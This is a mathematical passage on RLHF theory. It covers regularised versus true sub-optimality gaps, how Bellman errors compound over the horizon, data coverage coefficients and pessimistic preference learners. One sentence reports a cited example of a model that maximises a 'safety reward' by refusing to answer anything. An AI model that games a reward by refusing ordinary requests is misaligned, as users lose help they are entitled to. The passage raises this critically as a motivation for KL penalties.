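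The regularised gap can also make a policy look better than it is. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* proves that the reference policy has a regularised gap of at most $H^3/(8\beta)$, so when $\beta$ is large enough, a learner needs no data to meet a given target for this gap. In the running example at $\beta=1$, the fair-coin policy has a regularised gap of 0.016 but a true gap of 0.275. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) notes that an algorithm with very low penalised regret (total shortfall during learning) may still have high ordinary regret.

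Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that the penalised optimum is the right target. A policy that maximises a reward is typically deterministic, but a language model should give varied answers and remain faithful to what it learned before preference training. They give the example of a model trained on a "safety reward", which can maximise it by refusing to answer anything. Their other reason is that the learned reward contains errors. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) adds that a learned preference model is accurate only near the data used to train it.

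Only the first of these two arguments supports a penalised benchmark. Errors in the learned reward are a good reason to use a penalty during training, but they do not change which policy is best, because both gaps are defined with the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues reason this way when they treat the learned reward as a proxy, penalise departures from the original policy, and judge the result by the true reward.

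The argument from diversity and refusals is stronger, because its premise is that even the reward behind people's comparisons leaves out something they want. The penalty then stands in for what is missing, so $\beta$ is part of the goal and nobody should tune it just to get a smaller bound. Regularised gaps at two temperatures measure success against different goals, so comparing them does not show which policy is better.

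*Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) compares the learned policy with the penalised optimum but counts only the unpenalised cost. This difference in cost is the estimation error from the split through the penalised optimum, and it equals 0.202 in the running example.

Adding $\beta K(\pi^*)$ to a bound on the regularised gap gives a bound on the gap in true return. With a uniform reference policy, keeping this added term at most $\varepsilon$ requires $\beta\le\varepsilon/(H\log|A|)$. A temperature this small removes the faster statistical rates that a later section derives from the penalty. Nika and colleagues point out that two-stage RLHF can set $\beta$ to zero, but DPO cannot, because its estimation error grows as $\beta$ shrinks.

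## Carrying per-step errors through the horizon

In a sequential problem, an error about a late step also affects the estimated values of earlier steps and can change the decisions made there. The return a policy can lose from an error of size $\varepsilon$ depends on the horizon length and on whether the error is in a reward, a whole return or a value.

### The recursive error bound

Suppose a learner works backwards from the last step and assigns an estimate $\hat Q_h(s,a)$ to every state and action. Its policy $\hat\pi$ then gives each state the estimated value $\hat V_h(s)=\sum_a\hat\pi_h(a\mid s)\,\hat Q_h(s,a)$, with $\hat V_{H+1}=0$. The Bellman error is

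$$b_h(s,a)=r_h(s,a)+\mathbb E_{s'\sim P_h(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[\hat V_{h+1}(s')\big]-\hat Q_h(s,a).$$

The Bellman error at step $h$ measures only the mistake at that step, because it takes the estimates for later steps as given. The learner in the running example knows the transitions and adds up its estimated rewards correctly, so each Bellman error is the true reward minus the estimated one. The error is 0.1 for L and the better action in A, −0.1 for R and the better action in B, and zero for the two worse actions.

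Let $e_h(s)=|V_h^{\hat\pi}(s)-\hat V_h(s)|$ be the error in the value of the learner's own policy. Subtracting the learner's estimate from the Bellman equation for $\hat\pi$ gives

$$e_h(s)\le\mathbb E_{\hat\pi}\big[\,|b_h(s_h,a_h)|+e_{h+1}(s_{h+1})\;\big|\;s_h=s\,\big],\qquad e_{H+1}=0.$$

This is the recursive error bound: the value error at one step is at most a new local error plus the expected value error at the next step. Applying it to its own last term, again and again, unrolls it into a sum:

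$$e_1(s_1)\le\mathbb E_{\hat\pi}\big[|b_1|+e_2(s_2)\big]\le\mathbb E_{\hat\pi}\big[|b_1|+|b_2|+e_3(s_3)\big]\le\dots\le\sum_{h=1}^H\mathbb E_{\hat\pi}\big[|b_h(s_h,a_h)|\big].$$

Each Bellman error contributes once to the value error at the start, weighted by how often the policy visits that state and action. If no Bellman error exceeds $\varepsilon$, the value error at the start is at most $H\varepsilon$. For the learner without a penalty, the estimated value is 0.9 and the true value is 0.7, so the value error is 0.2, which equals $H\varepsilon$.

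A policy can be poor even when the learner's value estimate is close to the optimal value. For example, if the optimal value is 1.0 and the learner estimates 0.9, the estimate is off by 0.1, but the learned policy's true value could be 0.7, a loss of 0.3. Bounding this loss requires tracking per-step errors under both the learned policy and the optimal one.

### An exact identity for the gap

Take any policy $\pi$ and follow it through the true problem. The estimated values of the intermediate states cancel in the sum

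$$J(\pi)-\hat V_1(s_1)=\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{h=1}^H\big(r_h(s_h,a_h)+\hat V_{h+1}(s_{h+1})-\hat V_h(s_h)\big)\Big].$$

By the definition of the Bellman error, the reward plus the expected next value equals $b_h+\hat Q_h$. Therefore

$$J(\pi)-\hat V_1(s_1)=\sum_{h=1}^H\mathbb E_\pi\big[b_h(s_h,a_h)\big]+\sum_{h=1}^H\mathbb E_\pi\big[\hat Q_h(s_h,a_h)-\hat V_h(s_h)\big].$$

For $\pi=\hat\pi$ the last sum is zero, because $\hat V_h$ is the average of $\hat Q_h$ under $\hat\pi$. Writing the equation once for $\pi^*$ and once for $\hat\pi$ and subtracting gives the Bellman-error identity:

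$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)=\underbrace{\sum_{h=1}^H\mathbb E_{\pi^*}[b_h]}_{\text{errors along }\pi^*}-\underbrace{\sum_{h=1}^H\mathbb E_{\hat\pi}[b_h]}_{\text{errors along }\hat\pi}+\underbrace{\sum_{h=1}^H\mathbb E_{\pi^*}\Big[\sum_a\big(\pi_h^*(a\mid s_h)-\hat\pi_h(a\mid s_h)\big)\hat Q_h(s_h,a)\Big]}_{\text{choice term}}.$$

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) prove this decomposition in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*. If the learner is greedy, the choice term is never positive, because the learner takes the action with the highest $\hat Q_h$ in every state and no other policy can have a higher average of $\hat Q_h$ there. Jin and colleagues call the choice term "optimization error", a name that already had three other meanings. They call the errors along $\hat\pi$ "spurious correlation", because the learned policy and the errors depend on the same data.

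In the running example, only the rewards have errors, so the three terms contribute the same 0.2, 0.2 and −0.1 as in the reward-swap identity. The Bellman-error identity also covers learners with a wrong transition model, and learners whose value estimates come from a neural network and satisfy no Bellman equation.

If $\hat Q$ is the exact Q-function of some policy $\pi'$, every Bellman error is zero, and the calculation leaves

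$$J(\pi)-J(\pi')=\sum_{h=1}^H\mathbb E_\pi\big[\mathrm{Adv}_h^{\pi'}(s_h,a_h)\big].$$

This is the performance difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford (2002) prove for discounted problems in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, using the same cancellation. The lecture notes *Approximate Planning* distinguish this version from two others, one for the same policy in two MDPs and one in which both the policy and the MDP differ. The last is needed when a learner plans with an estimated model.

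With $\pi'=\pi^*$, the lemma expresses the gap as the sum of the optimal advantages that the learned policy loses along its own path. The penalised learner from the earlier calculation chooses R with probability 0.715 and loses 0.3 each time, which contributes 0.215 to the gap. Worse actions in A add 0.010 and worse actions in B add 0.007, for a total of 0.232.

A similar identity holds for the regularised gap. Let $\hat\pi$ and $\hat V$ now solve the soft Bellman equations with estimated Q-values. The one-state identity for the KL penalty replaces the choice term by a divergence:

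$$\mathrm{SubOpt}_\beta(\hat\pi)=\sum_{h=1}^H\mathbb E_{\pi_\beta^*}[b_h]-\sum_{h=1}^H\mathbb E_{\hat\pi}[b_h]-\beta\sum_{h=1}^H\mathbb E_{\pi_\beta^*}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\beta,h}^*(\cdot\mid s_h)\,\|\,\hat\pi_h(\cdot\mid s_h)\big)\Big].$$

For the penalised learner this is $0.176+0.086-0.104=0.158$. Dropping the divergence gives a bound linear in the errors. Tracking the penalty more carefully can give a bound in the squared errors instead, as the section on faster rates shows.

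### Which error does the multiplier apply to?

The identity extends the earlier bound of $2H\varepsilon$ for reward errors to any greedy learner whose Bellman errors are at most $\varepsilon$ in absolute value. In the running example, the bound is 0.4 and the gap is 0.3.

The bound of $2H\varepsilon$ cannot be tightened to a smaller multiple of $H\varepsilon$ in general. Suppose the first action commits the agent to one of two corridors, and each of the $H$ steps gives a reward of $0.5+\varepsilon$ in the left corridor and $0.5-\varepsilon$ in the right one. A learner that estimates every reward as 0.5 is off by at most $\varepsilon$ per step, but it rates the corridors equally. If it chooses the right one, it loses exactly $2H\varepsilon$. The loss in the running example is below its bound only because the learner's errors are slightly larger than needed to reverse its choice.

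The errors from learning with human feedback are not always in per-step rewards. Trajectory comparisons lead to errors in return differences, and action comparisons by people who judge by $Q^*$ lead to errors in Q-value differences. The multiplier depends on the type of error. The table assumes a learner that maximises its estimates exactly and uses no KL penalty.

| Quantity known to within $\varepsilon$ | Largest gap, $H$ steps | Largest gap, discounted |
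|---|---|---|
| Difference in return between any two trajectories from the start | $\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon$ |
| Difference in $Q^*$ between any two actions in the same state | $H\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ |
| $Q^*$ for every state and action | $2H\varepsilon$ | $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ |
| Reward, with known transitions, or $\hat Q$ in the sense of a Bellman error of at most $\varepsilon$ | $2H\varepsilon$ | $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ |

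The rows for $Q^*$ follow from the performance difference lemma. If every estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of $Q^*$, the action with the highest estimate is at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than the optimal action, and the agent can lose this much at every step. Singh and Yee, in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, prove the discounted bound by considering the state with the largest loss $L$. The greedy action there loses at most $2\varepsilon$ and leads to states where the loss is again at most $L$. Hence $L\le2\varepsilon+\gamma L$, which gives $L\le2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$.

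The last two rows of the table contain the same multiplier but apply it to different errors. Bellman errors of $\varepsilon$ can accumulate into errors in $Q^*$ as large as $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. Converting Bellman errors into value errors and then applying the bound for value errors therefore gives $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, while applying the identity directly gives $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. For $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, these bounds are 20 and 0.2, in a problem where the highest possible return is 100. Similarly, the largest error in $Q^*$ in the running example is 0.2, and multiplying it by $2H=4$ gives 0.8 instead of 0.4.

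Xie and Jiang (2020), in *Q\* Approximation Schemes for Batch Reinforcement Learning*, prove the direct bound with the signs of the errors kept. For a greedy policy, the gap is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times (the average Bellman error along the optimal policy minus the average along the learned one). An overestimate at one state can offset an underestimate at another on the same path. Taking absolute values, or squaring the errors to make them easier to minimise, removes this cancellation.

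### When the squared horizon is real

The smaller bound requires the final estimate to have small Bellman errors, which common algorithms do not ensure. Each round of fitted Q-iteration, the theoretical prototype of many deep reinforcement learning methods, fits a new function to the observed reward plus the discounted value under the previous round's function. Even if every round fits well, the last function can be far from satisfying the Bellman equation, because its target was computed from the previous function.

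Scherrer and Lesner (2012), in *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, show that the resulting loss can be as large as $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ when each round of value iteration has an error of at most $\varepsilon$. Their example has states 1, 2, 3, and so on. In every state $i$ above 1, the agent can move to state $i-1$ with zero reward or stay with reward $-2\varepsilon(\gamma-\gamma^i)/(1-\gamma)$. Moving is always optimal. With suitably placed errors, however, after $k$ rounds the estimated value of staying in state $k+1$ equals that of moving, so the greedy policy may stay there forever.

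With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, the penalty for staying approaches 0.198 per step as $k$ grows, and the total discounted penalty approaches 19.8. One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ arises because errors from successive rounds accumulate until an action with a penalty appears to have none. The other arises because a fixed policy repeats the same mistake at every later step.

Scherrer and Lesner remove the second factor without improving the estimates. The agent follows the last round's greedy policy for one step, the previous round's for the next step, and so on. In the example, it stays once and moves at every later step, so it loses at most 0.198. Their general bound for this method tends to $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. A finite-horizon learner that computes a separate policy for each step already does this, so its bound contains $H$ rather than $H^2$.

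Xie and Jiang instead study algorithms that estimate the Bellman error itself. This is difficult when transitions are random, because the squared difference between $\hat Q(s,a)$ and one observed reward plus the value of one observed next state includes the variance of that next value. Minimising it would favour functions whose next values vary little, even if they are wrong. One algorithm subtracts an estimate of this variance, obtained by fitting a second function. The other averages the errors without squaring them, weighting the data to approximate the states and actions that different policies would visit. Both achieve the single factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, but both require an additional class of functions that is rich enough for the task.

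### Backups that amplify errors and backups that do not

The recursive error bound adds the next step's value error without enlarging it. Whether this is justified depends on the backup, the rule that turns the Q-values of a state's actions into the state's value. It is justified for the ordinary maximum, because if every Q-value changes by at most $\eta$, the largest one also changes by at most $\eta$.

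The soft Bellman backup has the same property. Suppose $q(a)\le q'(a)+\eta$ for every action. Then

$$\beta\log\sum_a\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)\,e^{q(a)/\beta}\le\beta\log\Big(e^{\eta/\beta}\sum_a\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)\,e^{q'(a)/\beta}\Big)=\eta+\beta\log\sum_a\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)\,e^{q'(a)/\beta}.$$

Exchanging $q$ and $q'$ gives the bound in the other direction. The bound does not depend on $\beta$, although the exponentials change very quickly at small temperatures. This is because the slope of the soft value with respect to $q(a)$ is the probability of $a$ under the penalised optimum. These probabilities sum to one, so a small change in the Q-values changes the soft value by a weighted average of the individual changes. In the running example at $\beta=0.1$, the estimate for the better action in A is 0.1 too low and the estimate for the worse action is right, so the soft value of A is about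 0.09 too low. The soft Q-value of L is about 0.19 too low, within the limit of 0.2.

The model of human choice that Li and colleagues use has a different backup. There the value of a state is the average Q-value under the person's own noisy choices, $v=\sum_ap(a)\,q(a)$ with $p(a)$ proportional to $e^{q(a)}$. Raising $q(a)$ raises $v$ directly and also makes the person choose $a$ more often. The slope is

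$$\frac{\partial v}{\partial q(a)}=p(a)\big(1+q(a)-v\big),$$

which can exceed one. With two actions whose Q-values differ by 2.4, the slope for the better action is about 1.1. If one good action competes with 1,000 equally bad ones that are 6.9 worse, the person chooses the good action half the time and the slope is about 2.2.

A factor slightly above one makes a large difference over a long horizon. If $e_h\le\varepsilon+\rho\,e_{h+1}$ with $\rho\neq1$, unrolling gives

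$$e_1\le\varepsilon\,(1+\rho+\dots+\rho^{H-1})=\varepsilon\,\frac{\rho^H-1}{\rho-1}.$$

Over 50 steps, the bound is about $10\varepsilon$ for $\rho=0.9$, $50\varepsilon$ for $\rho=1$, and about $1{,}164\varepsilon$ for $\rho=1.1$. In the choice model, the person's discount factor multiplies the slope, so if the slope is 1.1, a discount factor below about 0.91 would bring the product below 1.

Li and colleagues' method keeps errors from compounding by estimating the person's Q-values at each step from the choices at that step and applying the averaging backup only once to each estimate. Errors would compound if the method instead estimated the rewards and predicted the person's values by working backwards through many noisy choices.

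Extrapolation can amplify errors too. Suppose a learner represents the value at step $h$ as an unknown coefficient $w_h$ times a known feature of the state. Its data contain only states with feature 1, and each transition multiplies the feature by 1.1. The fit for $w_h$ then multiplies any error in $w_{h+1}$ by 1.1, so the error can reach the $1{,}164\varepsilon$ from above even though each regression fits its own data to within $\varepsilon$. Xie and Jiang point out that iterative methods can diverge even with simple linear functions.

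The Bellman-error identity still holds in this case, with no amplifying factor. An agent that starts at feature 1 reaches features of 1.1, 1.21 and so on, where a fitting error of $\varepsilon$ produces a larger Bellman error. The Bellman error is about $107\varepsilon$ at step 50, and the sum over all steps is again $1{,}164\varepsilon$. A limit of $\varepsilon$ on the Bellman error therefore helps only if it applies in the states the policy visits. The next section covers states missing from the data.

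### Errors measured on another policy's states

A learner may perform well in the states that one policy visits and badly elsewhere. This can make the sub-optimality bound grow quadratically with the horizon instead of linearly.

Consider a corridor of 50 steps in which the right action pays 1 and leads onward. The wrong action pays nothing and drops the agent into a pit with no further reward. A learner copies a person who always acts correctly, and in the states the person visits it picks the wrong action only 1% of the time. An error rate of 1% over 50 steps might seem to cost about 0.5. But a mistake at step $h$ forfeits the rewards of all $H-h+1$ remaining steps, so the performance difference lemma gives

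$$\text{gap}\le0.01\sum_{h=1}^{50}(50-h+1)=0.01\cdot\frac{50\cdot51}{2}=12.75.$$

The actual gap is about 10.9, since the agent can fall into the pit only once. If the agent could climb out immediately, so that each mistake lost it a single reward, the gap would be 0.5. Records of good behaviour contain no examples of recovery, and the person's data would look the same in both versions of the corridor.

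Kakade and Langford find a second horizon factor in a related situation. In their method, the agent can restart from states drawn from a chosen distribution $\mu$. The algorithm stops when, averaged over the states its policy visits, no change of action promises an improvement of more than some $\varepsilon$. The bound on the gap from the desired start is then

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)\le\frac{\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\max_s\frac{d^{\pi^*}(s)}{\mu(s)},$$

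where $d^{\pi^*}$ is the normalised discounted distribution of the states that the optimal policy visits. One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ comes from adding up advantages over the horizon. The other comes from the change of states. Only a share $1-\gamma$ of the policy's discounted visits is sure to follow $\mu$, since the agent may wander anywhere after the first step. At $\gamma=0.99$ that share is 1%, so an average possible improvement of 0.001 leaves room for one of 0.1 in the states that matter.

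In preference learning, the choice of comparisons determines where the reward estimate is accurate. Hu, Li and colleagues argue in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that people should mostly compare behaviour from the current policy. In their first experiment, an agent learns to reach a goal on a plane from eight comparisons of short path segments. Random selection and selection by disagreement between several reward models often picked segments that the current policy would rarely produce. The agent learned faster when recent segments were picked. In simulated walking and running tasks, performance declined when 20% or 50% of the comparisons came from the whole history instead of recent behaviour.

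They support the idea with a bound on the error in a policy's Q-function. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average absolute reward error over the states and actions that $\pi$ visits, and let $\alpha$ be the average error from computing the Q-function under the estimated reward. Their bound on the average total error is

$$\mathbb E_{d^\pi}\big[|Q^\pi-\hat Q^\pi|\big]\le\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}+\alpha.$$

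A single state that leads back to itself attains this bound. If its estimated reward is too high by $\varepsilon$ at every step, its value is too high by $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, and an evaluation error of $\alpha$ in the same direction adds to that.

The proof has a gap, however, because it assumes that $d^\pi$ stays the same after one more step of $\pi$. This is true of a stationary distribution but not of the discounted visitation distribution. Suppose $\gamma=0.9$, the agent passes through a fixed sequence of states, and the reward estimate is wrong by 1 in the 20th state only. With $\alpha=0$, the average value error is 0.27, twice the formula's bound of 0.135. An error late in a trajectory affects the values of many earlier states, all of which are included in the average.

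The sub-optimality gap depends only on the value at the start, where the bound holds. For discounted visits, the visitation formula gives $|J(\pi)-\hat J(\pi)|\le\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, and we add the evaluation error at the start to this bound.

Even then, the result concerns a single policy. Accurate rewards along the learned policy's path keep the learner from overestimating the value of its own policy, but the Bellman-error identity also contains the errors along the optimal policy. If nobody compares behaviour like the optimal policy's, the learner may never identify the optimal policy as better. Hu and colleagues' experiments suggest that this was not the main obstacle in their tasks, where a policy could improve in small steps.

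### Unknown transitions and the role of variance

When the learner must also estimate the transitions, a Bellman error includes the error in the expected value of the next state. That value can be as large as $H$, so a small error in a probability can have a large effect. Suppose that in the corridor example the agent always acts correctly but has a 1% chance at each step of falling into the pit and missing that step's reward. If the learner estimates this probability as zero, the estimated value is too high by the same 10.9. Mastin and Jaillet study policies that are optimal for estimated transition probabilities and bound their loss under the true ones. They track how the errors grow backwards in time and give an example that attains their bound.

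Errors also grow with the horizon when rewards are inferred from observed choices. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) shows that an error in the transition probabilities causes a reward error up to $H$ times as large, because the inferred reward has to make up for the wrong value of the next state. Adding up reward errors over the horizon contributes another factor of $H$. Since errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, the $H^2$ factor in the error becomes $H^4$ in the number of samples. The paper also allows rewards to differ from step to step, which spreads the data over $H$ times as many unknowns and raises the requirement to $H^5$.

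Simple bounds on transition errors use the largest possible spread of the next value. Suppose the learner has seen $N$ transitions from every state and action at every step. The estimated average of the next value then has a standard error of $\sigma_h/\sqrt N$, where $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of the true next value. This deviation is at most $H/2$, so the errors add up to at most

$$\frac{H^2}{2\sqrt N}.$$

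Jin and colleagues' bound for MDPs with linear structure also grows like $H^2$, because the uncertainty they allow at each step is proportional to $H$.

But the next value cannot have a spread of order $H$ at every step. Consider a fixed deterministic policy $\pi$. The difference between its actual and its expected return is a sum of surprises, one per transition:

$$r(\tau)-J(\pi)=\sum_{h=1}^H\Big(V_{h+1}^\pi(s_{h+1})-\mathbb E\big[V_{h+1}^\pi(s_{h+1})\mid s_h,a_h\big]\Big).$$

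Each surprise has mean zero whatever happened before, so the surprises are uncorrelated and their variances add up to the variance of the return. A return between 0 and $H$ has a variance of at most $H^2/4$. Therefore

$$\sum_{h=1}^H\mathbb E_\pi[\sigma_h^2]\le\frac{H^2}{4},\qquad\text{and so}\qquad\sum_{h=1}^H\frac{\mathbb E_\pi[\sigma_h]}{\sqrt N}\le\sqrt{\frac{H}{N}\sum_{h=1}^H\mathbb E_\pi[\sigma_h^2]}\le\frac{H^{3/2}}{2\sqrt N}.$$

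This reduces the error by a factor of $\sqrt H$, or the number of samples needed by a factor of $H$. For $H=100$ and a target error of 1, the simple bound requires $N=25$ million and the variance bound requires 250,000. The true requirement may be much lower. If a fair coin decides at each transition whether the next state gives a reward of 1 or 0, every $\sigma_h$ is at most 0.5, and 2,500 samples are enough by the same calculation.

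A complete proof needs more than this because the learner's Bellman errors contain its estimated next value, which depends on the same data as the estimated transitions. *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?* (2020) bounds the Bellman error mainly by the standard deviation of the optimal next value, divided by the square root of the number of visits. Further terms, which account for the difference between estimated and optimal values and for the number of possible states, shrink faster but can dominate when data are scarce. Chen and colleagues note that much of the earlier theory gave sharp guarantees only above an enormous sample size and that researchers have settled the best possible sample sizes for the main finite MDP models only very recently.

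Reward scaling can hide part of the horizon dependence. *Nearly Horizon-Free Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2022) assumes that an episode's total reward is at most 1 and that the same transition probabilities apply at every step. After $K$ episodes, the main term of its bound on the gap is of order $1/\sqrt{Kd_m}$, where $d_m$ is the smallest probability with which the data visit any state and action. Only logarithms of $H$ remain. With rewards of up to 1 per step, the same bound would contain a factor of $H$. The factor is $H$ rather than $H^{3/2}$ because observations from all steps help to estimate a single set of transition probabilities. When each step has its own probabilities, the corresponding result in the paper's comparison needs $H$ times as many episodes.

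None of these reductions applies to errors in the reward. Random transitions produce deviations that partly average out, but a reward estimate can be wrong in the same direction at every step, as in the example of the two corridors, where the learner loses $2H\varepsilon$. When a language model writes text token by token, the transitions are known and deterministic, so all $\sigma_h$ are zero and only the reward and planning errors remain.

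## Accounting for states and actions the data miss

The bounds in the previous section add up errors over the states and actions that a policy visits. The data limit these errors only where there are observations. A complete bound therefore needs both a measure of how well the data cover the behaviour that matters and a learner that avoids poorly covered choices.

### Two coverage coefficients

Let $\mu$ be the distribution of the recorded trajectories, and let $\mu_h(s,a)$ be the probability that a recorded trajectory is in state $s$ taking action $a$ at step $h$. For a target policy $\pi$, which produces trajectory $\tau$ with probability $d^\pi(\tau)$, define

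$$C_{\text{step}}(\pi)=\max_{h,s,a}\frac{d_h^\pi(s,a)}{\mu_h(s,a)},\qquad C_{\text{traj}}(\pi)=\max_\tau\frac{d^\pi(\tau)}{\mu(\tau)}.$$

If $C_{\text{step}}=4$, the target visits each state-action pair at most four times as often as the pair occurs in the data. $C_{\text{step}}$ is infinite if the target visits a pair that never occurs in the data, and $C_{\text{traj}}$ is infinite if the target produces a trajectory that never occurs there. $C_{\text{step}}$ is never larger than $C_{\text{traj}}$, because the probability of visiting a pair is a sum over the trajectories that pass through it.

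$C_{\text{traj}}$ can be larger than $C_{\text{step}}$ by a factor exponential in the horizon $H$. Suppose there is one state, and at every step the data policy independently takes the target's action with probability $1/C$. Then $C_{\text{step}}=C$, but the data policy produces the target's whole trajectory with probability $C^{-H}$, so $C_{\text{traj}}=C^H$. For $C=2$, this is 1,024 at 10 steps and about $10^{15}$ at 50. Zhan and colleagues state the same relation as a proposition, but $C_{\text{traj}}$ is infinite in their proof because the dataset never contains the target's trajectory.

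The two coefficients are equal when each final state can be reached in only one way, because a final state-action pair then belongs to a single trajectory. This holds in the running example, where both coefficients of the optimal policy are 4 if the data come from fair coin tosses. It also holds for a language model whose state is the entire text so far.

### From data error to error under the target policy

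For any non-negative function $g$ of a state and action,

$$\mathbb E_{d_h^\pi}[g]=\sum_{s,a}\mu_h(s,a)\,\frac{d_h^\pi(s,a)}{\mu_h(s,a)}\,g(s,a)\le C_{\text{step}}\,\mathbb E_{\mu_h}[g].$$

Estimation theory usually bounds the mean squared error, so let $g=f^2$ for an error $f$. The average absolute error is at most the root-mean-square error, which gives

$$\mathbb E_{d_h^\pi}|f|\le\sqrt{\mathbb E_{d_h^\pi}[f^2]}\le\sqrt{C_{\text{step}}\,\mathbb E_{\mu_h}[f^2]}.$$

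If the root-mean-square error is 0.01 in the data, it is at most 0.02 under the target when the coefficient is 4, and at most 0.32 when the coefficient is 1,024.

If the data include the reward at each step, $f$ is the reward error at a single step and the coefficient is $C_{\text{step}}$. Trajectory comparisons instead bound the error in the difference between two returns. This error depends on two whole trajectories, so the same calculation gives $C_{\text{traj}}$.

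Both coefficients allow for every error function, including those the reward class rules out. With linear rewards, the factor $\|v\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}$ from the estimation bounds also accounts for states and actions the data miss, and it is often much smaller.

### Why the plain estimate fails

The simplest learner fits the reward by maximum likelihood and maximises the estimated return. Zhu and colleagues construct a one-step problem with four actions in which this learner's expected gap is at least 0.1 for every $n>1$. In the same problem, a pessimistic learner has a gap of at most a constant times $\log(1/\delta)/\sqrt n$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. They simulated the problem 100 times at each of several sample sizes between 10 and 500. The estimated coefficients approached the true values in the data norm, but the simplest learner's policy remained poor, while the pessimistic learner's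 gap shrank towards zero.

A problem with three actions shows how this can happen. Let the rewards of $a$, $b$ and $c$ be 1, 0.5 and 0. Of the $n$ comparisons, $n-1$ are between $a$ and $b$, and one is between $a$ and $c$. With probability $\sigma(-1)\approx0.27$, the person picks $c$. The fitted reward of $c$ then exceeds that of $a$, because no other comparison includes $c$, so the learner chooses $c$ and loses 1. More comparisons of $a$ with $b$ do not help, so the expected gap stays near 0.27 however large $n$ becomes. The data norm still tends to zero, because the pair with the large error has a weight of only $1/n$.

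The trouble comes from the learned-policy term in the reward-swap identity, since the most exaggerated estimates usually belong to actions with little data.

### How pessimism removes the learned-policy term

A pessimistic learner, such as the one from Pace and colleagues, evaluates each policy under the least favourable reward in a set $\mathcal R$ of rewards that fit the data well. In the three-action problem, the single answer leaves the reward of $c$ almost unconstrained, so the worst-case reward of $c$ is low. Many answers show that $a$ beats $b$, so the learner chooses $a$ once $n$ is large enough.

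The learner again measures each policy against a baseline, which can be any known policy or distribution of trajectories. Let $\Delta_r(\pi)$ be the return of $\pi$ under reward $r$ minus the baseline's return under the same reward. The learner's policy $\hat\pi$ maximises the score $\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\Delta_r(\pi)$. If $\mathcal R$ contains the true reward $r^*$, then for any target policy $\pi$,

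$$\begin{aligned}J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)&=\Delta_{r^*}(\pi)-\Delta_{r^*}(\hat\pi)&&\text{because the baseline cancels}\\&\le\Delta_{r^*}(\pi)-\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\Delta_r(\hat\pi)&&\text{because }r^*\text{ is in }\mathcal R\\&\le\Delta_{r^*}(\pi)-\min_{r\in\mathcal R}\Delta_r(\pi)&&\text{because }\hat\pi\text{ has the highest score.}\end{aligned}$$

The target policy is the only policy in the last line, so the data need to cover one good policy, not every policy the learner might choose. If the data cover the optimal policy badly but a slightly worse policy well, one can use the worse policy as the target and add the small gap between its value and the optimal value to the bound.

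### The FREEHAND theorem

Zhan and colleagues' algorithm FREEHAND applies this rule to the likelihood-based confidence set described earlier. Its theorem uses a coverage coefficient designed for preferences. Let

$$e_r(\tau^0,\tau^1)=\big(r^*(\tau^0)-r^*(\tau^1)\big)-\big(r(\tau^0)-r(\tau^1)\big)$$

be the error of a candidate reward $r$ on a pair of trajectories. The coefficient is

$$C_{\text{pref}}(\pi)=\max\left\{0,\ \sup_{r\in\mathcal G}\frac{\mathbb E_{\tau^0\sim\pi,\ \tau^1\sim\text{baseline}}\big[e_r(\tau^0,\tau^1)\big]}{\sqrt{\mathbb E_{\text{data pairs}}\big[e_r(\tau^0,\tau^1)^2\big]}}\right\}.$$

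It is the largest ratio between the error that matters for the target and the error visible in the data, over the candidate rewards in the class $\mathcal G$. If $\mathcal G$ contains the true reward and the transitions are known, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\pi)-J(\hat\pi)\le C_{\text{pref}}(\pi)\,\kappa\,\sqrt{\frac{c\,\log(\mathcal N(1/n)/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The proof combines the three lines above with the definition of $C_{\text{pref}}$ and the likelihood bound.

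$C_{\text{pref}}$ depends on the choice of baseline. If the baseline is the target, $C_{\text{pref}}$ is zero, so the learned policy is at least as good as the baseline whenever the confidence set contains the true reward. Zhan and colleagues recommend using the distribution of one of the two trajectories in each recorded pair. $C_{\text{pref}}$ is then at most $\sqrt{C_{\text{traj}}}$, where $C_{\text{traj}}$ is taken relative to the distribution of the other trajectory.

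In the linear version by Zhu and colleagues, a reference vector $v$ replaces the baseline. They give the example of two actions with features $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$. Comparisons between these actions depend only on the second coefficient, so the data can't be used to estimate the first. Without a reference vector, the coverage factor for the first action is unbounded because it includes the first coefficient. Subtracting $v=(1,0)$ removes that coefficient and reduces the factor to at most 1. They suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as $v$.

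FREEHAND can be very cautious when data are few. In the running example's 120 comparisons, the better route through A and the better route through B each make up a third of the trajectories, and the two worse routes make up a sixth each. This mixture is the baseline here. Equal returns for all four trajectories fit the answers slightly better than the true rewards do, so any likelihood-based set that contains the true rewards also contains equal returns. Under equal returns no policy beats the baseline, so no policy has a positive score, and FREEHAND returns the baseline. This policy chooses A or B with equal probability, then takes the better action two thirds of the time. It earns 0.767, compared with 0.7 for the learner that maximises the plain estimate.

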